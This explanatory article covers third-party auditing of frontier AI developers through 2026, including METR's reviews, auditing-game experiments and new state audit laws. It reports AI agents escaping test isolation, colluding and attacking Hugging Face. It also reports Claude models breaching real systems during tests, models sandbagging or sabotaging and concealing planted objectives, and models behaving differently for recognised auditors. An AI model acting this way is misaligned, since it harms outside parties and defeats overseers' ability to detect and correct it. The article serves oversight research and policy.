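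In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but had to trust Anthropic's account of that evidence.

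The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

Why they agree matters more than the agreement itself, because models keep getting more capable. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, it might stay low for the next model, but the current model's limited ability offers no such protection. Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared on October 20, three months after the date the report covers.

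The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but to its credit, it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

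METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly broad questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field helped persuade it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and published its original and updated reviews together. A yes-or-no certificate like ForHumanity's would have recorded METR's agreement but not its criticism of the evidence.

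### More access, less to show

METR soon had access to much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on extensive private information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

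Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous, but it could also justify withholding almost any detailed evidence on the subject.

The extra access seems to have mattered. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report would have found it much harder to question the company on this point.

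The October review used little private evidence and had no redactions, while the November assessment used a lot and was heavily redacted. If this pattern continues, the public will be able to check less of auditors' reasoning as auditors get better access, so auditors' independence will matter more.

### Four levels of assurance

METR negotiated different terms for each of these reviews. Brundage and colleagues want to replace such arrangements with regular audits of the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. For example, a model could pass every behavioural test while the company stored its weights on a badly protected server or ignored the employee who was supposed to approve its release.

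Under one proposal, auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, they would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. METR covered only a small part of this in its ten days with Opus 5.5.

The paper calls its four levels of confidence AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

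| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Heavy | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information | Less | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | The auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
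| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out serious deception | Almost none | Not yet feasible |

Most of METR's tests before release appear to fit the first level. At the second, an auditor might compare a company's account of its training runs with its computing records and ask employees about any differences. But a dishonest company could alter the records and coach the employees, much as PIP's staff hid industrial silicone before each inspection. At the fourth level, the auditor would need evidence that the company couldn't falsify, and researchers still have to invent much of the technology for that.

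How long an audit takes also depends on what the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions. They also suggest another review after a major release or serious incident, and automated tools to continuously monitor changes in a model's behaviour or settings.

A high level means the auditor can be more confident in the findings, whatever they are. A reckless company could in principle undergo an AAL-4 audit and get a terrible report. Companies might still advertise the level as if it were a safety rating. Staff of METR and Apollo Research also co-wrote the paper, and both organizations would probably gain work and access from such a system.

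### An attack that began as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. A mistake in the benchmark made some of the exercises impossible, and agents given these began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 11, some began attacking Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 eventually took part. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test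 was scored.

This happened without OpenAI releasing anything, so an audit in the week before a public launch would have come too late. An auditor could have found some of the weaknesses before the exercises began by checking that every task had a solution, that agents were isolated from each other and from outside companies, and that someone would notice and stop any that weren't.

METR's June finding about cheating might also have been a reason for stronger precautions. But the exercises included agents from several models, so the finding alone doesn't explain the attack. Few people would have predicted from cheating on software tasks that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company.

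OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

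OpenAI chose the questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could also redact non-public information, but METR wrote that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where its report said otherwise. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand, so they couldn't check it.

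### Outside testers can cause harm too

Some of the other accidents in 2026 happened in tests that outsiders ran or designed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that AISI, the British government institute, gave to Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately provided internet access, as it normally did then, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard.

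Claude models broke into real outside systems in four other incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same evaluation partner built all the tests involved. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Removing a model's safeguards lets testers measure what it can do, but can also make a test more dangerous than ordinary use. Auditors who test a model's hacking ability therefore need an isolated environment, and someone else should check that the isolation works.

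### What should count as "before deployment"?

The usual view is that outside reviews should take place before a model's public release. In a January 2025 essay listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous earlier and that testing before release isn't an adequate way to manage the risk. Anthropic's risk report describes a separate review before the company starts using a model internally. This is an improvement, but it could still miss an accident during the tests that come before internal use.

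At the other extreme, having an auditor examine each model before anybody ran it would be impractical. Developers train many experimental versions, most of which never leave the company, and an auditor can't learn much about a model's behaviour without running it.

It makes more sense to require a check whenever a model is about to gain the ability to do more damage, such as before its first hacking test without safeguards, its first connection to the internet, or its first use by staff with access to important systems. For the earliest tests, the auditor could inspect the test environment and leave the model until later. Similarly, inspectors approve a laboratory to handle dangerous microbes without approving every sample.

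Regular reviews can cover what happens between these moments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally over one month, regardless of their release plans. METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses, according to results METR published in October. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of AI agents misbehaving, for example by faking results or escaping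 a test environment.

### Evaluators inside the company

Occasional audits will miss a lot if a model can do harm at any stage of development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the plan whether or not its competitors did.

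Anthropic began outside reviews in October. The Japanese news editor Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff later received office space, company computers and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, a clear improvement on the terms of the October review.

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards have raised objections about redaction and about capture, in which inspectors gradually adopt the outlook of the company they inspect. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw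 from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

METR can reply that it takes no payment from developers for these assessments and has other funding. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also discloses its conflicts of interest, and its reviews of Anthropic have been quite critical. It called the risk report's evidence far from adequate, which a thoroughly captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

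Reviewers also face non-financial pressure. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR admits it worried that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says this worry influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The comparison with banks is also weaker than Amodei suggests. Bank supervisors have legal powers to demand documents and order changes, and banks can't revoke their access. Yet a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Requiring evaluators by law, which American lawmakers began to consider in 2026, would stop AI companies from revoking access but wouldn't necessarily prevent deference. Replacing the evaluators every few years and temporarily barring them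 from taking jobs at the company might help. Brundage and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction.

The dispute over redaction is harder to settle. Anthropic no longer has a veto, so it can't suppress a whole analysis, but redacting the evidence for a conclusion makes that conclusion much less persuasive. METR has the right to tell readers when something has been redacted. A better safeguard would be to give the full text to a regulator or another independent reviewer, who could judge whether each redaction was justified. Financial and nuclear secrets get similar treatment, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to let the company make the final decision.

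Outside access can have benefits regardless of what the evaluators publish. Anthropic's first search for incidents in its hacking tests covered about 141,000 records and found three. While collecting material to share with METR, the company discovered that it had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The episode suggests that even a weak outside check can make a company search more thoroughly. It doesn't resolve the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and Gyges suspects that embedding METR is an attempt to avoid real oversight.

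Developers also take a security risk when they give outside evaluators access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's computers, as they now do at Anthropic, should reduce this risk, but it also lets the developer see more of their work.

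### What employees may tell an evaluator

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. During the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI staff answered METR's questions and collected data it requested.

An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what is missing. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an audit starts, on what employees may discuss and through which channels. They could also let employees speak to the evaluator without a manager present. But a company that writes these rules can also interpret them, so employees would be safer if the law protected honest disclosures to an auditor. American law already forbids executives of listed companies from misleading their financial auditors and protects employees who report suspected fraud to regulators.

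## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted flaw

An evaluator with good access and frank answers from staff may still miss a serious flaw in the model. Real audits can't show how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the flaws that auditors missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

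### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain that Anthropic had trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. In a later version of the game, described in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, this motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors had to identify the motive to win, so noticing a habit was not enough.

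*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers planted such an objective in a public copy of the model. They trained the copy on invented documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it further to discourage it from admitting the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the original model and three found the objective. This shows that competent auditors can find a flaw that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to establish how often. If they were a random sample of auditors, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

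Anthropic then gave the same task to AI agents, which can attempt it many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which help users interpret the numbers inside a model. Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agents, so the results may overstate their ability.

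Outside testers of frontier models seldom see the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) showed that agents can sometimes find the planted flaw without that data by using a tool that translates a model's internal state into plain language. According to a summary by Noqta, agents with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without it.

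### Are a model's outputs enough?

Most outside auditors had only black-box access to models when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was inadequate. A model can receive far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors mainly find the problems they think to look for. They can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a separate filter is blocking its bad answers. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them while leaving the underlying cause in place.

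With full access, auditors can use the model's internals to search for failures, or train the model further to see whether a dormant ability appears. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, training data and the developer's own test results. To protect the developer's secrets, they suggested letting auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

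*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats access to outputs as the minimum an audit needs. Outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, and auditors can test them regardless of the system's design. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

The planted flaw can be sandbagging, in which a model hides a dangerous ability by doing badly on tests. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were sound but could have odd, harmless habits meant to mislead the auditors. In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three sound models. They used prompts, transcripts and tests of the models' internals, which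 gave a correct warning about one sandbagger but also false alarms.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But if an auditor only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, the hidden ability matters more than the reason for hiding it, so permission to train was clearly valuable for that purpose.

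AuditBench gives less support to the idea that more access produces better audits. It consists of 56 altered versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each one through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

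| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| All setups, on the hardest type of model (average) | 22.2% |

The three best tools all relied on the models' outputs, but they also required control over the exact text the model received. A public chat window doesn't allow that, so "access to outputs" can mean different levels of access. Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models but lowered it by about four percentage points on the hardest.

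The agents often used their tools badly, so this doesn't show that access to internals is useless. In two-thirds of the attempts where they could have the model continue a plain text, they never did. The "honesty" tool made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating those faults. The agents also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

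Introspection adapters, an April 2026 method that does need the weights, did slightly better. The researchers altered hundreds of copies of a model in known ways, then trained an add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench attempts. The next-best method scored 53% at the time, but AuditBench now gives 58% for its best tool, which leaves almost no gap. On the public copy of Anthropic's model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 odd habits but never the objective behind them. In November, researchers at Google DeepMind improved a similar method. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reports that AuditBench models correctly described their own hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often.

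Casper and colleagues were right that some flaws are very hard to find from outputs alone. But an auditor also needs the skill to use extra access, which a law guaranteeing access can't provide.

### Do automated auditors do better than people?

Anthropic has tested the combined automated and human audit it uses before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who normally does this job then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

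The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was hard to find among thousands of other results. The human succeeded by reading the most suspicious transcripts. Differences in concealment probably explain much of the contrast with the sandbagging game, where 160 hours produced one correct answer.

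People had less of an advantage in an experiment by Redwood Research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in records of research instead of in models. They gave 25 auditors 22 records, 12 of them sabotaged. For each record, an auditor had 90 minutes, all the code and logs, AI assistance and unlimited computing power. If one sabotaged and one honest record were picked at random, the auditors would have rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59% of the time.

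The human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. Claude Fable 5.1 identified 32% and GPT-6 Astra 26%, even though the models couldn't run experiments. The models probably did better than the humans, though the differences could be due to chance. The models also found some flaws that every human missed, and humans found one that every model missed, so it makes sense to use both.

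Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who criticised Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). He says that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them none. That is an exaggeration, but the Redwood auditors had nearly everything in writing and still missed most of the flaws.

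Automated audits are cheap to repeat, but repetition helps less when auditors tend to miss the same flaws. In the Redwood experiment, each flaw got nearly five human audits on average, and auditors missed a given flaw entirely 74% of the time. If the misses had been independent, about a quarter of the flaws would have escaped every auditor. The actual share was 48%, because some flaws were hard for all the auditors to find. An AI auditor run a hundred times could also miss the same flaws each time.

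### Models that respond to who is asking

In one of AuditBench's planted behaviours, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally. An agent using ordinary chat rarely discovered this. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

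In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported a milder effect that nobody had planted. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans.

With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented AI employees had a similar but smaller effect.

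These averages are small, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to treat Emily Bender's as suspicious. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

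An average shift of one or two points wouldn't ruin an audit. A greater concern is that a model could behave much better for someone it recognised as an auditor, and its written reasoning might not show this. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning records from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in under 3% of those from the latest Claude and GPT models. The trend isn't universal, since the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 63%.

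Auditors can repeat some tests under ordinary identities and compare the results, which is another reason for an assessor to sign up as a normal customer. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could use deliberate tests to look for new problems, and samples of real use to check whether the model behaves the same outside the tests. Before release, however, the only real use to sample is inside the company.

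A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and didn't take it. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its internal state into text, the result included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This translation method sometimes invents details, so auditors should treat such a passage as a lead to check against other evidence. Still, the case is a strong argument for giving auditors access to internals, because the outputs alone would have looked like good behaviour.

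### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is more reassuring when fewer models are flawed to begin with and when auditors find flaws more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and auditors never flag a sound one. If they find 75 of the flawed models, the other 25 are among the 925 that pass, so a model with a clean report still has a 2.7% chance of being flawed. If they find only 20, then 80 of the 980 that pass are flawed, and the chance is 8.2%, hardly better than the 10% before the audit.

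| Flawed models the audit finds | Sound models it wrongly accuses | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2.7% | 100% |
| 58% | None | 4.5% | 100% |
| 20% | None | 8.2% | 100% |
| 51% | 31% | 7.3% | 15% |

The 75% in the first row matches the success rate of Anthropic's four teams, and the 58% in the second matches that of the best AuditBench tool. The 20% in the third is close to the average on AuditBench's hardest models and near the bottom of the range consistent with three of four teams succeeding. An audit with no false alarms would have to find 91% of flawed models to bring the chance of a flaw down to 1%.

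The last row uses the human auditors' results from the Redwood experiment at one possible cut-off for suspicion. Because false alarms are so common, a model with a bad report has only a 15% chance of having a real flaw, and a regulator who blocked every such model would mostly block sound ones.

These calculations use success rates from auditing games, and real flaws may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow extra training may leave traces that a flaw arising during normal training wouldn't. But Taylor and colleagues had one team try to defeat the auditors, which may have produced models that were harder to catch than models whose sandbagging arose by accident.

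Auditors in these games also knew they had good reason to look for a flaw. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Redwood told its auditors that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. A real auditor who has examined twenty sound models in a row may search the next one less carefully. Nobody knows how many frontier models have a serious hidden flaw, so the 10% is an assumption.

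A regulator could measure some of this directly by occasionally including altered models among those it sends to auditors. Because the regulator would know the right answer for the altered models, this would partly replace the repeat measurements that kept Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. It would also show whether an auditor's claim to a high AI Assurance Level is justified. Developers would have to help make the altered models, and the regulator would have to keep auditors from learning which models were altered.

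## The 2026 audit laws of Illinois and California

In 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require developers of the most capable AI models to hire independent auditors. California passed two laws about the auditors. None of these laws provides for testing auditors with altered models. Illinois leaves developers to find competent auditors, while California will rely on applications, conflict-of-interest rules and complaints.

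### Who needs an audit in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of one of the California bills.

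The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning single incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejected a million applicants. O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn that assessment schemes can neglect the harms that affect people most. Other laws would have to address discrimination and false fraud accusations.

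From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The yearly audit requirement starts on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. For example, a company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and be subject to the requirement from April 1.

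Under the Illinois statute, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee from January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Skadden, also gives January 2027 as the effective date, but the law firm Cooley says the whole law takes effect in January 2028.

The statute requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, although both firms also describe the audit as a check on compliance with the whole Act. Section 10 covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, the summaries sent to the state about risks from internal use, and the honesty of the company's public statements. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with section 15, which requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or section 20, which protects whistleblowers. An auditor might still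 notice an unreported incident, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents.

### Independence and access

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety.

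These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but the auditor still depends on the client for future work. Gujarat's experiment addressed this problem by assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally. Illinois doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. It also doesn't license auditors or clearly ban them from selling the client other services. The state will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could have collected the auditors' fees in the same way.

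The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the Act. This is a big improvement on voluntary reviews of frontier developers, where the company decides what to share. The company may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or forbidding notes and copies. Some of these rules are sensible, because stolen weights or training methods could do a lot of damage. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of records, or to show later what a conclusion was based on.

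The section on access doesn't mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and a company that wanted a thorough audit would probably agree. But a reluctant company could offer only documents, which proved to be of little use to PIP's inspectors.

Employees who talk to the auditor may also lack protection from retaliation. The Act bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act on it, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test would have to rely on another law for protection, or also report it to the Attorney General.

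### The report, and the version the state receives

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and possible improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw. Readers will therefore be able to tell a serious audit from a superficial one, which was often impossible with New York's hiring audits.

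Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Cooley writes that the state gets "the audit report" and doesn't mention redactions. Levi and colleagues write that the state gets the redacted copy, and the statute supports them. Even when officials ask to see the report, the developer has to show them only a version "with redactions".

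A developer can remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text.

Section 15 of the Act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently thought officials might sometimes hold one. A developer could hand it over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit. But section 10 doesn't oblige the developer to provide it, so officials will normally have to take the company's word that a redaction was justified. The auditor, who has seen everything, could judge this better. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would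 have the outside evaluator publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate, but Illinois doesn't require this.

Developers will also have legal reasons to be careful about what auditors write down. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers secret. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028, so that companies can fix problems before anyone has to publish them. This would be good for safety if companies do fix the problems.

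### A yearly audit instead of approval before release

Illinois doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a model before its release. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run three tests before every release to check whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, but it releases a model in February 2028 after running only two. An auditor who starts work in September might discover the missing test in October, and the public might read about it in November, when the model would have been in use for nine months.

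The Attorney General could sue the developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, those penalties are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The Act provides no power to take the model off the market and gives people harmed by the model no new right to sue.

The developer also writes the framework, so if it had promised only two tests, the auditor would have had no broken promise to report. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's law on frontier AI, argues that checking compliance is only one of four jobs an outsider should do. The others are repeating the developer's tests of what its models can do, testing the safeguards by attacking them, and judging whether the framework would control the risks if the developer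 followed it perfectly. Illinois clearly requires only the compliance check.

The audit could still prevent some harm before release. A manager who wants to skip the third test knows that an auditor may find out, and a company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report before or at the release of each new model, summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so, though the admission would be embarrassing. The law is best seen as a way to make developers keep promises that used to be voluntary, and its value will depend on how specific those promises are.

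### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, is the closest precedent already in operation. Cooley cites it as a sign that the Illinois requirement is less unusual than it looks. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their legal duties, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, such as threats to children or elections.

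| | Illinois | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The platform |
| Limits on the auditor | No financial interest in the client and no fee that depends on the result | No fee that depends on the result, no related consulting for a year before or after, and no more than ten years in a row |
| Access | "Materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Data, premises and answers to questions |
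| Result | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | "Positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" |
| What the regulator receives | A redacted report | The full report |
| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Firms like these know how to collect and document evidence, and they will probably compete for the Illinois audits too. But they would have to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models.

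The European rules are stricter on nearly every point in the table. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. In Illinois, the auditor can make recommendations, but the developer doesn't have to answer them. Europe has the same conflict of interest, since a platform that disagrees with its auditor can hire another one the next year. It also has a similar difficulty with criteria. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but the law doesn't spell out how to judge whether the platform did enough about the risks.

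### California regulates the auditors

California took a different approach with two laws, neither of which requires AI companies to be audited. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9.

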